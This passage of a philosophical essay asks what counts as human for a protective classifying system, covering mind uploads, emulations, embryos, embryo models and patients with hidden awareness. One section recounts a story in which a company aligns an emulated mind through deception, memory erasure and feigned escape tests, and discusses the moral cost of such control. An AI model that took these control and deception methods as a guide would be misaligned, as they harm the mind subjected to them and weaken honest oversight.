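4. If it disappeared suddenly, one replacement ended it. But the engineers could have replaced that part in ten smaller steps, and the same question arises about those. Eventually, either the change is gradual after all or one tiny part makes the difference between a rich mental life and none, which is very hard to believe.
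5. If it faded, there was a time when Dave had lost, say, all experience of colour, but was thinking normally and sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. He would have been conscious but completely out of touch with his own experience. This is hard to believe too.
6. So his consciousness probably stayed, and a fully electronic brain with the same organisation is conscious.

An upload has that organisation, so it should be conscious as well.

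A common reply is that a simulation can lack the properties of what it simulates. A simulated rainstorm, for example, isn't wet. Chalmers agrees about the rainstorm but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of, while being a computer depends only on how it is organised. Neither example settles the disagreement, which is about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like being a computer.

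Biological theorists can resist step 5. The engineers chose chips that would leave Dave's behaviour unchanged, so he would say nothing had changed even if his consciousness had gone. His report is therefore no evidence either way. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton's syndrome, for example, patients who are blind from brain damage insist that they can see. The comparison is imperfect, because those patients' brains process information abnormally, whereas Dave's processes it exactly as before. The argument makes it fairly plausible that uploads would be conscious, but doesn't prove it.

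Chalmers also predicts that people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives have partly electronic brains and behave normally. He is probably right, but people would stop doubting even if he were wrong about consciousness, because their friends would behave normally either way.

Another objection applies to uploads that run on ordinary computers. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, holds that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. In a brain, each neuron physically acts on many others. In an ordinary computer, the simulated neurons are numbers in memory, and shared processors update them. According to this theory, an electronic brain with one chip per neuron, wired like the original, could be conscious while an upload running the same calculations on a hospital server was not. The theory's defenders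 have to accept a strange consequence, though. If engineers replaced Dave's neurons one at a time with radio links to such a server, his consciousness would fade without his noticing.

Most experts are open to the possibility of conscious machines. Bradley and Saad cite a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it. In a survey of consciousness scientists, 67% thought machines could be conscious and 12% thought they couldn't. Neither question was about uploads, which seem like better candidates for consciousness than most machines because they copy something we know is conscious.

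### Whether the upload would be the person scanned

Even if the right organisation guarantees that an upload is conscious, it doesn't guarantee that the upload is the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and the same kind of conscious states, but if someone kills Chalmers, the twin's survival doesn't save him.

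The answer may depend on the uploading method. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it thinly and record each layer, which leaves no original. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate one neuron at a time and then replace it. Non-destructive uploading would record a working brain in full detail without harming it, but no foreseeable scanner could do this. Chalmers also discusses reconstructing someone from videos, writings and other people's memories. People who doubt that a brain scan preserves the original person will usually doubt this method too.

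Chalmers's argument for pessimism starts with the non-destructive method, which leaves both BioDave and DigiDave:

1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The first premise seems true because Dave's own body has gone home. The second seems true because the computer receives the same data in both cases. An optimist could reject the second premise by saying that Dave continues as whoever is most closely continuous with him, which is DigiDave if the body is gone. But suppose technicians scan Dave on Monday and his body dies in an accident on Tuesday. It would be odd if DigiDave, who was a different person on Monday night, became Dave because of an accident elsewhere.

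Chalmers thinks optimists about uploading do better to treat the case as fission, in which Dave survives, in the sense that matters, as both BioDave (the original) and DigiDave (the upload). This makes it harder to explain why only BioDave should keep the house.

The argument for optimism starts with the gradual method. Suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months.

1. Replacing 1% of someone's brain doesn't turn him into someone else, so Dave is the same person after each month as before it.
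2. If a is b and b is c, then a is c. So the fully uploaded Dave is Dave.
3. The engineers could do the same thing in hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to see why speed would matter.
4. Replacing everything at once seems no different in principle from replacing it over a few seconds.
5. So Dave also survives instant destructive uploading.

The first two steps look like the argument that a heap of sand never stops being a heap, because removing one grain never makes the difference. Dave may survive less and less as the months go by, though the brain already replaces much of its matter over the years, and few people think this is slowly killing them.

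The last step is weaker. Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the stages in between are what preserve Dave's identity. Sailors who replace a ship's planks one at a time still have the same ship, but a shipyard that builds an exact duplicate has made a new one. Instant uploading looks more like building the duplicate. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but would hesitate before trying it.

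An animalist can accept part of the optimistic argument. While the engineers are replacing Dave's neurons, his heart still beats and his cells still metabolise. The chips could be replacement parts in a living animal, like an artificial heart. On this view, Dave could survive all 100 months and die only when someone disposes of his body and keeps the computer running. The replacement process is harder for defenders of the embodied-mind view, who have to decide whether a brain made of chips is still the same brain.

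In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that people would survive a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Another 31% thought or leaned towards thinking it would kill them. Among those with a psychological view of identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those with a biological view.

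Asking DigiDave whether he is Dave won't settle the question. He remembers lying down in the scanner and will sincerely say that he is Dave, whether BioDave is dead or alive. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) cares about whether any future experiences will be his own, and he thinks no theory explains what makes an experience his. He therefore considers uploading a gamble, although a dying person has nothing to lose by it. Gäb admits that he can't explain how he survives from one day to the next either. He says he just knows that he does, but DigiDave would say the same about surviving the upload.

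A system told to release money only to Dave therefore can't rely on memories, passwords or sincerity, because it would then have to pay every copy of him.

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human ('Mind Uploading')*, think philosophers have neglected the role of other people. They argue that personal identity is largely a social construct, and compare uploading to the way Tibetan Buddhists recognise each new Dalai Lama as the same individual as the last. On their view, DigiDave's claim to be Dave depends partly on whether Dave's friends and institutions keep treating him as Dave. This is a plausible account of who gets Dave's job, but a much less plausible answer to whether Dave should fear the scanner. As Williams argued, a person can't learn from other people's conventions whether he will feel pain.

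### Whether the upload is human

The case for calling an upload human is that it has a human mind, with human memories, values and fears, and that it exists because a human did. Bamford and Danaher call the result of uploading a "synthetic human". The case against is that an upload has no cells or metabolism and was not born. It isn't an organism, so it can't be a human organism.

Part of this dispute depends on whether DigiDave is the same person as Dave. If he is, he was born, went to school and is perhaps 60 years old; otherwise, he is a few hours old and has memories of somebody else's childhood. Even if he is Dave, he might no longer be human, just as a caterpillar survives becoming a butterfly but is no longer a caterpillar.

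The four standards of correctness give different results for an upload. It isn't human by the biological standard. By the moral standard, a conscious upload with an adult's mind and concerns should probably count as much as the adult did, so a protective system should include it. The usage standard probably doesn't settle the question yet. On ideal reflection, people might agree that a conscious, reasoning upload is a person but still disagree about whether to call it human.

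A system could avoid much of this conflict by recording that the upload is not a human organism but may need the same protection as one.

### Three kinds of emulation

An ordinary human has a typical human mind and a particular history. An exact emulation of Dave keeps both, though people dispute whether the history really belongs to the emulation. Other emulations could lack one or the other.

Suppose the owners of Dave's upload edit its mind until it is no longer typical of humans, removing its need for sleep, then its grief, then its fear of death and its attachment to particular people. Chalmers thinks someone could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. On this view, the result could still be Dave, although hardly anyone would recognise his mind as human.

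The toy classifier shows why such edits could be dangerous. One version of the either-way rule gave a weight of 0.2 each to a human body, genome and parents, and 0.15 each to memory, reasoning, language and self-awareness, with a threshold of 0.5. An exact upload scores 0.60 and counts as human. If its owners erase its memory, it scores 0.45 and doesn't. A living man who loses his memory scores 1.05, because he still has his body, genome and parents. The upload has only the mental features, so under a rule like this its owners could remove its protection by deleting one of them.

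The third kind is an emulation of an average human brain, not a copy of any particular person's. Bradley and Saad describe one called Emma. In their story, a company called OpenMind scans thousands of volunteers and sets many of Emma's parameters to the average of theirs. At first, her mind barely works. This is plausible because the average of things that work doesn't always work. If one person walks clockwise around a lake and another walks anticlockwise, the average of their routes goes through the water. Emma thinks coherently only after the computational equivalent of millions of years of trial and error.

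Emma isn't the same individual as any earlier human, so the arguments about Dave don't apply to her. A system that protected uploads only because they continued people it already protected wouldn't protect her on that basis. Yet she ends up with abilities that match or exceed those of a normal adult. She may also be a more realistic case than DigiDave, because in the story OpenMind can build Emma long before anyone can copy a particular person.

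| | Exact emulation of Dave | Heavily edited emulation of Dave | Average emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same individual as an earlier human? | Disputed | Disputed, and depends on how gradual the editing was | No |
| Biological standard | Not human | Not human | Not human |
| Usage standard | Unsettled | Unsettled, with a weaker case for "human" | Unsettled |
| Ideal reflection | A person, if conscious; "human" is unsettled | A person, if still conscious and able to reason; "human" is doubtful | A person, if conscious; "human" is unsettled |
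| Moral standard | Include, if conscious | Probably include, if still conscious, though some edits could change what harms it | Include, if conscious |

Only the biological standard gives a firm answer for all three, and it doesn't distinguish any of them from a spreadsheet.

### The moral status of emulations

Bradley and Saad use Emma to argue that the process of making an emulation safe could wrong it. AI researchers call this process alignment, which means getting a system's goals to match what people want. The argument runs roughly as follows:

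1. An emulation like Emma plausibly has interests that matter as much as an ordinary human's.
2. Aligning her would involve treating her in ways that would be gravely wrong if done to a human.
3. It is very hard to justify this treatment or to align her without it.
4. So there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning emulations like her until someone solves these problems.

The second premise is persuasive mainly because of the story. When Emma makes a choice that OpenMind dislikes, its engineers erase her memory and adjust her mind. They trick her into believing she has escaped to see what she does. They make her afraid whenever she has certain thoughts, delete many of her copies and sell her labour without paying her. Bradley and Saad count ten kinds of wrong, including deception, confinement and the infliction of suffering. The last round of tests alone takes about 10 billion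 years of subjective time, spread over many copies.

Most of the process is automatic. If an AI system ran it under the instruction "do not let any human come to harm" and had learned the biological concept of a human, nothing OpenMind did to Emma would violate the instruction.

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind can't make up for the harm by giving Emma plenty of pleasure. They cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her. Pleasure for a later copy also does nothing for an earlier one that the company has deleted. Making Emma want everything that happens to her wouldn't solve the problem either, because engineers can only give her those wants through the long training that needs justifying, so she can't agree to it beforehand.

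OpenMind's better defence is that an unaligned Emma could be a disaster for humanity. Bradley and Saad agree that nobody should release her unaligned, but reply that the company created the danger by building her. This is a good reason not to build her, but it doesn't help decide what to do if she already exists.

The most serious objection is to the first premise. If consciousness requires biology, or a physical structure that ordinary computers lack, then Emma feels nothing and may have no interests to harm. Bradley and Saad find the theories that say so poorly supported. They think it is reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to a human's. Even a 1% chance of 10 billion years of mistreatment amounts to 100 million years in expectation.

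The 1% figure is a judgment, and someone convinced by a biological theory might go lower. The expected total can also mislead, because the copies are so alike that probably either nearly all of them matter or none do. At 1%, OpenMind's precautions would most likely protect no one. Still, nobody would accept a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale from an airline, and it is hard to see why an emulation company should get more leeway.

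The online essay *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* argues that emulations would clearly have moral status, because the features that matter are computational. This assumes that biological theories of consciousness are wrong. A commenter on the essay gives a reason to protect emulations that doesn't depend on consciousness. Emulations would share humans' evolved behaviour, so people could form alliances with them as they do with one another. That is a good reason to treat an exact emulation well, but a weaker one if someone has edited out the emulation's social instincts. It is also based on what people gain, whereas a being with moral status matters for its own sake.

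Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, answers the objection more directly by arguing that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can go well or badly for it. If he is right, wiping the hospital's server could wrong the upload even if it had never felt anything. But Mogensen accepts that, on some plausible views, only a conscious being can be autonomous, and on those views the objection still stands.

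## Embryos and fetuses

People classify fetuses every day, which nobody has ever had to do with uploads. Fetuses appear throughout ordinary data, in pregnancy guides, scan reports, sermons and court rulings, so a learner has plenty of examples. But people who agree on every fact about a ten-week fetus still disagree about whether it is a human being with a right to life.

The labels in the data conflict for the same reason. An expectant couple may show their friends a scan of "the baby", while staff at an abortion clinic call another fetus of the same age "pregnancy tissue". A capable learner could learn that the word depends on who is speaking and on whether the woman wants the pregnancy. It could then predict each speaker's word very well and still have no reason to prefer either label.

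Suppose 60% of the labels for ten-week fetuses are "human" and 40% are "not human". A classifier that minimises squared error, and can tell these fetuses apart from everything else, will learn to give them the average label, 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it will classify them as human. Its estimate will typically be off by about 0.05 with 100 labels, and by about 0.0005 with a million. But more labels only improve its estimate of the opinions of whoever supplied them. If engineers had collected the labels somewhere that only 45% of people said "human", it would classify the same fetuses as not human.

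In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) compares abortion with slavery to explain why facts about fetuses don't settle the dispute over abortion. Most people accept that nobody should enslave a being that has experiences, can think and use language, and has harmed no one. Anyone who accepts this principle and learns that slaves are such beings has to conclude that slavery is wrong. No principle about fetuses is as widely accepted. Tooley therefore separates the moral question of what properties give a being a right to life from the factual question of when a developing human acquires them. More data about fetuses can help answer the factual question but may not help with the moral one.

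### The stages of development

Doctors usually count the weeks of pregnancy from the woman's last period, about two weeks before fertilisation. A "ten-week fetus" has therefore existed for only about eight weeks. The dates below follow this convention.

| Stage | Week of pregnancy | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilisation | About 2 | Whether a process that takes about a day has a single moment at which a new organism begins |
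| End of possible twinning | About 4 | Whether an embryo that could still split is already an individual |
| First brain activity | About 6–8 in the brain stem, 20–28 in the cortex | The exact dates, and which kind of activity matters |
| Possible pain or consciousness | Estimates run from about 12 to 35 | The date, and what evidence would establish it |
| Viability (survival outside the womb) | About 22–24 with intensive care | Whether it matters morally, since it depends on the available care |
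| Birth | About 40 | Whether it changes the child's moral status |

Estimates of when pain and consciousness begin vary most. Some researchers think a simple kind of pain is possible from about 12 weeks, before the cortex is working. Heathwood, in *The Significance of Personal Identity to Abortion*, thinks consciousness very likely begins no earlier than 24 weeks after conception, and cites another estimate of 30–35 weeks. A fetus can't report what it feels, and pulling away from a needle may only be a reflex. Researchers also disagree about which parts of the brain consciousness requires, so better scans alone might not produce a consensus.

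If the 12-week estimate is right, a substantial minority of abortions might involve a conscious fetus, but on the later estimates almost none do. According to the American figures that Heathwood cites, 88% of abortions take place before week 13 and 99% before week 20.

Twinning raises the same problem as fission. If an early embryo is already an individual and then splits, it can't be identical to both twins. Some philosophers conclude that no individual exists until splitting is impossible, about 14 days after fertilisation. But an amoeba is a single organism before it divides, so an embryo's ability to split doesn't show that it isn't already an individual.

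Ronald Green, a professor of religion, argues that picking any point in a gradual process involves a choice. An article in Public Discourse replies that a particular human organism either exists or doesn't, unlike a heap of sand, which can be more or less of a heap. That may be true, but it leaves open when during fertilisation the organism starts to exist.

Tooley argues that neither viability nor birth could give a being a right to life. If a fetus learned a language in the womb, nobody would think it gained a right to life only at birth. A conjoined twin who can talk also has a right to life, even if separation would kill her. These examples are convincing, but birth could still matter because the child no longer depends on the woman's body.

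*Two kinds of embryo research* describes gradualism as the most common position. On this view, a fetus gains moral status gradually during pregnancy rather than at one decisive stage, which explains why people may accept the morning-after pill but want a much stronger justification for a late abortion. Gradualists still have to explain what makes the status increase. A system that stores only a yes or a no for each being could not represent their view.

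### The ambiguity in "a fetus is human"

The simple argument against abortion is that a fetus is human, humans have a right to life, and so a fetus has a right to life. Warren pointed out that the meaning of "human" tends to shift in this argument from the genetic sense to the moral one.

In *Why Abortion is Immoral*, Marquis (1989) opposes abortion but agrees that this argument is inadequate. A culture of human cancer cells is human and alive, and nobody thinks it is wrong to destroy one. Opponents of abortion can exclude the cells by talking about "human beings" instead, but an early fetus then less obviously qualifies, because it might become a human being only after a period of development.

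Marquis thinks "person" causes the same trouble for the other side. If a person is a being with certain mental abilities, defenders of abortion have to explain why those abilities give someone a right to life. If "person" just means a being with a right to life, they can't assume that a fetus isn't one, because that is what they are trying to prove.

An opponent of abortion can remove the ambiguity in "human being" by sticking to one definition. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Ethics of Abortion*, the philosopher Christopher Kaczor uses the term for any biological organism of our species. The premise that a fetus is a human being is then a true claim in biology, and the philosophical dispute is mostly about whether every such organism has a serious right to life.

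A learned concept can inherit the ambiguity. Suppose a system reads embryologists who write about human embryos and lawyers who write that every human has a right to life. If it takes "human" to mean the same thing in both, it will conclude that embryos have a right to life, though perhaps neither group meant that. Or it might read laws that permit abortion but forbid killing humans, infer that a fetus isn't human, and then get an easy biology question wrong. It could make either mistake even if everything it read was true in the sense its writer intended.

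### Whether every human organism has full moral status

The claim that every human organism has full moral status need not rest on religion. George and Tollefsen (2023), in *Embryo Research Ethics*, base human rights on what they call a rational nature. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings have basic rights because of the kind of being they are, and not because of what they can do at the moment. Someone under general anaesthetic can't reason but keeps all her rights.
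2. What matters about this kind of being is its basic natural capacity for thinking and choosing, whether or not it can use that capacity yet.
3. A human embryo is a human being at an early stage, so it has this capacity from the start.
4. So a human embryo has the same basic rights as an adult.

This view is attractive partly because it gives everyone equal rights. Reasoning ability comes in degrees, so if rights depended on it, cleverer people might seem to have stronger rights. But rights could begin at a threshold of reasoning ability, much as the right to vote begins at a certain age, and be equal for everyone above it.

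The best reply is that "capacity" covers two different things. A sleeping pianist has the capacity to play the piano, and so, in a looser sense, does a baby who could take lessons one day. The anaesthetised patient is like the pianist, because her brain still stores her language, memories and plans. The embryo has no brain, so the patient's rights are weak evidence that the embryo has rights too. Defenders of George and Tollefsen's view can answer that newborns can't reason either, and most people think newborns have full rights.

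Critics also use a thought experiment about a burning laboratory where you can save either a tray of embryos or one child. Most people would save the child, which suggests that they don't really think embryos matter as much. *The Scourges* replies that how wrong it is to kill is largely unrelated to how bad the death is, so someone could rescue the child first and still think it very wrong to kill an embryo. This is a fair point, since a parent who rescues her own child before five strangers doesn't think she may kill the strangers. But most people would save the child over a thousand embryos, even though few would save one unrelated child over a thousand other children.

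Green and others have also appealed to the large number of embryos that die naturally. Green asks whether we want to give much moral significance to something "with which nature is so wasteful", and says that between two-thirds and three-quarters of fertilised eggs fail to implant. *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* calls that figure incorrect. Even a correct figure would prove little, because for much of history a large share of children died before the age of five, and those children mattered just as much.

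### Warren's criteria and newborns

Warren's own argument starts from her five marks of a person, which include consciousness, reasoning and self-awareness.

1. Only persons have full moral rights.
2. A being with none of the five marks is not a person.
3. A fetus has none of them.
4. So a fetus does not have full moral rights.

The third premise is doubtful late in pregnancy. Warren accepts that a fetus of seven or eight months can apparently feel pain and may have rudimentary consciousness. But she argues that it is still less like a person than the average fish is, and that if its right to life depends on this resemblance, it has no more right to life than a newborn guppy.

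The most serious objection is that a newborn baby is not much more like a person than a nine-month fetus. Warren answered it in a 1982 postscript. She accepted that killing a newborn is not murder, but argued that in a society like hers it is almost never justified. Newborns are very close to being persons, other people want to adopt them, and most people would rather pay taxes for their care than let anyone kill them. These reasons compete with the woman's right to protect her own life and health only before birth, because afterward she can give the child up for adoption.

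But most of these reasons depend on other people. Most people think killing a baby would be just as wrong if nobody wanted to adopt it. Warren accepted that in a society too poor to care for its infants without endangering others, letting one die is not necessarily wrong. She knew that some readers would find this monstrous, and replied that popular beliefs can be mistaken. Her reply will not persuade someone who is more certain that killing babies is wrong than that any list of criteria is correct.

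Warren also denies that a fetus's potential gives it a right that could outweigh the woman's. She imagines that aliens capture a space explorer and plan to break up his body and turn its cells into hundreds of thousands of people like him. She argues that he may escape even though this prevents all those people from existing, and even if the aliens only want a day of his freedom.

She is probably right about the explorer, but his escape only prevents people from coming into existence. If each of us was once an embryo, an abortion ends the life of someone who already exists.

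### Tooley's continuing self and the kitten

Tooley's argument is about what it takes to have a right in the first place:

1. A being can have a right to something only if it is capable of wanting it.
2. The right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences. If someone completely reprogrammed your brain with another person's memories and personality, they would violate your right to life even though your body survived.
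3. A being can want to go on existing in this sense only if it has the concept of a continuing self and believes that it is one.
4. Fetuses and newborn babies have no such concept.
5. So they have no right to life.

People who are asleep, deeply depressed or brainwashed may not currently want to live, but killing them still violates their rights. Tooley allows for this by counting what they would want if they were awake or thinking normally. Unlike newborns, they already have the concepts needed to want to live.

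The first premise is the weakest. Marquis gives the example of a patient whose health insurance gives him a right to a treatment he cannot understand. Tooley considers a similar case in which a young child inherits an estate. He says the child has no right to the estate yet but will acquire one later, and that nobody else has a right to it in the meantime. This is consistent, but most people would say the estate already belongs to the child.

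Tooley accepts the conclusion about newborns and suggests that society could permit infanticide for a short period, such as a week after birth, until psychologists find out when a child first thinks of itself as a continuing self. He also thinks that some adult animals may have a right to life, in which case people are killing innocent persons for food.

His best-known argument is against appeals to potential. Suppose scientists discover a chemical that would make a newborn kitten grow into a cat that can think and talk as well as an adult human.

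1. Such a cat would have a right to life once it had grown up.
2. It would not be seriously wrong to decide against injecting an ordinary kitten and to kill it instead.
3. If two people have the same motive and neither has to make much effort, there is no moral difference between choosing not to start a process and stopping it before it has produced anything that matters.
4. So it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten that someone had injected by accident, as long as it had not yet developed the relevant abilities.
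5. A human fetus has the same potential as the injected kitten, so its potential can't be what makes it seriously wrong to kill it.

The third step is Tooley's moral symmetry principle. He supports it with the example of Jones, who wants Smith dead. It seems equally bad for Jones to shoot Smith or to gladly keep quiet about a bomb that is about to kill him. But in both cases Smith exists and loses his life. Stopping a process may harm a being that is already developing, even if not starting it would have harmed nobody. Someone who thinks the injected kitten has a claim to its future can therefore reject the principle and say that killing it is wrong while killing an ordinary kitten is not. Tooley needs another reason to think that nothing morally important is lost when the process stops early.

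### Marquis's valuable future

Marquis tries to get past the standoff over abortion by starting with an easier question, which is why it is wrong to kill an ordinary adult. His answer does not use the category of a person or of a human:

1. Killing an adult is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, with all its experiences, projects and enjoyments.
2. So it is seriously wrong, in the absence of very strong reasons, to deprive any being of a future like ours.
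3. A typical fetus has a future like ours.
4. So abortion is seriously wrong in most cases.

This account handles several difficult cases well. It explains simply why killing a newborn is wrong, and it would protect intelligent aliens. It would also allow euthanasia for some dying patients who have only pain ahead and want to die. Marquis claims only that losing such a future is enough to make a killing wrong, so killing someone who lacks one could still be wrong for other reasons.

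A rival explanation is that killing is wrong because it interrupts a life already under way, with its own activities and plans. This explanation would not apply to fetuses. Marquis replies that the past makes no difference, because killing a patient with a good future is wrong whether he has spent the last month in a coma, in agony or living normally.

Opponents of Marquis's argument often object that contraception also prevents a valuable future. Marquis answers that contraception deprives nothing of such a future, because before fertilisation there are an egg and hundreds of millions of sperm, and no particular combination of them exists yet. This answer works only if none of us was ever an unfertilised egg. Heathwood points out that it is natural to think of a newly fertilised egg as the same egg as before, in which case each of us was once unfertilised.

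The deeper objection is that Marquis's argument depends on what we are. A fetus can lose a future only if it is the individual who would have lived it. On the biological account it is that individual, but on the psychological account and the embodied-mind view, none of us was ever an early fetus. Heathwood concludes that a psychological account would undermine the argument, since nearly all abortions take place before consciousness is likely.

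Tim Burkhardt's objection to Marquis's argument depends on what we are, although some philosophers think the argument can be judged without settling that question. Burkhardt imagines Fiona, a fetus due to be aborted on Monday. If nobody aborted her, she would split in two on Tuesday, and both halves would grow up. Neither would be Fiona, so on Marquis's account the abortion seems to deprive her of only a day. Without the second twin, it would have deprived her of a whole life. Burkhardt finds it hard to believe that the extra twin makes such a difference, and concludes that mere biological continuity can't have the moral importance that Marquis needs. *Identity Matters* (2023) replies that the same reasoning, if sound, would refute the biological account of what we are.

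Parfit's view of survival suggests another reply, even if the biological account is true. If psychological connection with one's future is what matters, death may be a much smaller loss to an early fetus, which has no such connection, than to an adult. Marquis would have to show that being the same organism is enough to make the loss equally great.

None of these arguments alone settles how to treat a pregnant woman. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a full right to life does not automatically include a right to use someone else's body. In her example, kidnappers connect you to a violinist who will die unless he shares your kidneys for nine months, and she thinks you may disconnect him. Warren replies that this fits pregnancy from rape much better than other pregnancies, where the woman may bear some responsibility. In the hospital, a system that classified the ten-week fetus as human would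 still have to decide whether the woman's need for the drug justified the injury.

### Embryo models grown from stem cells

Biologists can now grow structures that resemble early embryos without using an egg or sperm. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which publishes guidelines for this work, calls them stem cell-based embryo models. Its *Glossary* defines them as groups of cells that reproduce key stages of embryonic development in three dimensions.

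From 2021 to 2025, the ISSCR guidelines divided embryo models into two classes. "Integrated" models included the tissues that support an embryo, such as those that form the placenta, and "non-integrated" models lacked some of them. BioNews' *Complexity without ethics* explains that integrated models faced stricter oversight because they had greater potential. But some supposedly non-integrated models developed complex, advanced structures, and the ISSCR dropped the distinction in 2025.

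The ISSCR (2025) updated its guidelines in August of that year, and they now put all these models in one category. Every three-dimensional model needs a clear scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight. According to the ISSCR's summary, researchers must not transfer a model to the uterus of a human or an animal, or grow one outside the body to the point where it might be viable. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026) proposes returning to two levels of oversight, so the classification may change again.

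Because of these models, two definitions of an embryo that used to cover almost the same things no longer do. The first defines an embryo by its origin, as whatever results from the fertilisation of a human egg. Noonan's rule that anyone conceived by human beings is human also relies on origin. The second defines an embryo by its potential, as whatever could develop into a baby.

The definition by origin is easy to apply and excludes every embryo model. But if a future model grew into a healthy child, she would not be human under Noonan's rule, taken literally, because nobody conceived her. A cloned child would raise a similar problem, since cloning replaces fertilisation with the transfer of a cell's nucleus into an egg.

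The definition by potential would include the model that became this child, but potential depends on the surroundings. In 2023, Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed a legal definition that required cells to be supported by elements that function as the placenta and uterus. In GEN's *New Definition of Embryo, Embryo Models Proposed*, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun objects that a fertilised egg in a laboratory dish lacks this support, yet researchers already call it an embryo and treat it as one. One could reply that it would develop if a doctor transferred it to a uterus. But with enough technology a skin cell might develop too, as in Warren's story of the explorer. The definition by potential must therefore distinguish supporting something's development from turning it into something else.

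A learner could adopt either definition without anyone noticing. In the toy classifier, an embryo model might count as a living human body with a human genome but no human parents, coded 1100. The equal-weights rule scores it 0.5, which is not above the threshold, so it narrowly fails to count as human. A rule with the weights (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.6) ignores parents and scores it 0.6, so it counts as human. Both rules classify every adult, newborn and chair correctly, because every baby so far has had human parents.

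An answer based on potential would also be difficult to check. The most direct way to find out whether a model could become a baby is to transfer it to a woman's uterus, which the guidelines forbid. Researchers can compare its cells with an embryo's or experiment with animal models, but that evidence is indirect. A system that went by potential might therefore have to treat some models as possible embryos for as long as researchers followed the guidelines.

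## Severely altered minds and the argument from marginal cases

An embryo has no mind yet, but it can usually develop one. Some humans have lost the mind they had, and others will never have one like most people's. Philosophers call humans "marginal cases" if they lack the mental capacities that many theories treat as the basis of moral status. This is a technical term and not a judgment of anyone's worth, but many disabled people and their families object to it.

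The label "marginal cases" covers very different conditions. A patient in a permanent vegetative state sleeps, wakes and usually breathes on her own, but shows no sign of awareness. In 2018 American neurologists recommended replacing "permanent" with "chronic", because a few patients improve after doctors have stopped expecting it. An infant with anencephaly is born without most of the brain and usually dies within days. The brain stem may keep the infant breathing, but most doctors think such an infant is never conscious.

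A woman with a profound cognitive disability may never talk and may need help with every meal, but she is conscious, can feel pleasure and pain, and can love particular people. A man with advanced dementia may have no more language than she has, but he once had an adult's full mental life, including wishes about how his life should end. A brain injury or disease can change someone's character completely while leaving memory and intelligence intact.

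A rule that protects every conscious human covers the disabled woman, the man with dementia and the person whose character has changed, but a rule that requires reasoning might cover only the last.

### Awareness without behaviour

It can be very hard to tell from the outside whether a patient is conscious, and without sensitive tests, doctors misdiagnose nearly 40% of cases. In 2006, researchers put a young woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis. According to *Consensus on covert awareness*, her brain activity mirrored that of healthy volunteers. In a later group of 54 patients, two with the same diagnosis managed the task, as did three who had shown slight and inconsistent signs of awareness. One patient answered yes-or-no questions about the past by imagining movement for one answer and a place for the other.

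Scanners are impractical for routine use, so researchers have turned to EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes the work of Jan Claassen's team at Columbia University, which in 2019 found signs of hidden awareness in 15% of unresponsive patients with brain injuries. When someone told these patients to make a fist, their brain activity showed that they were trying, though their hands didn't move. In the team's 2026 study, a voice asked 41 unresponsive patients to change the frequency of a beeping tone in their headphones by trying to open and close their hands. After a little training, about one in three could do it, within days of their injuries. Those who succeeded included every patient in whom a separate test had found hidden awareness.

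But EEG recordings are noisy, and software can find a response where there is none. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, ran ten published methods on recordings of patients whom nobody had asked to do anything, so every positive result was false. Seven of the methods gave positive results for at most 6.9% of patients, but the other three did so for 14% to 23%. Repeating a test also produced more false positives. With one method, the share of patients with at least one rose from 14.1% after one run to 62.9% after seven.

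If 15 out of 100 unresponsive patients are aware, a test that detects all 15 but also gives a positive result for 23% of the others will produce about 20 false positives, so most of its positive results will be wrong. The method that Claassen's team used in 2019 did much better, with false positives in 6.9% of one group of patients and 3.4% of another. Probably more than half of the 15% of patients who originally tested positive were aware.

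A negative result isn't conclusive either. One of the methods recognised only 9 of 47 stroke patients who were asked to imagine moving their hands.

Most of Claassen's patients had been unresponsive for only a few days, so his percentages don't apply to someone who has been unresponsive for ten years. Still, a system that judged minds by behaviour would have classified the woman imagining tennis as having no mind. It could make the opposite mistake about an upload that talks fluently but feels nothing. A hospital system that reads "permanent vegetative state" in a patient's notes is getting her doctors' conclusion, which may be wrong.

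### The argument from marginal cases

Suppose the diagnosis is right and we know exactly what each patient can think and feel. Most people believe that every born human matters more than any pig. The argument from marginal cases challenges them to explain why. It goes back at least to Porphyry, a third-century philosopher who opposed eating meat, and a modern version runs like this:

1. If every human has full moral status and no other animal does, some morally relevant difference must explain this.
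2. The difference can't be an advanced capacity such as reasoning or language, because some humans lack it.
3. It can't be a simple capacity such as feeling pain, because many animals have it too.
4. It can't be species membership alone, because that is no more relevant in itself than race or sex.
5. There is no other difference that would do.
6. So either some animals have full moral status or some humans lack it.

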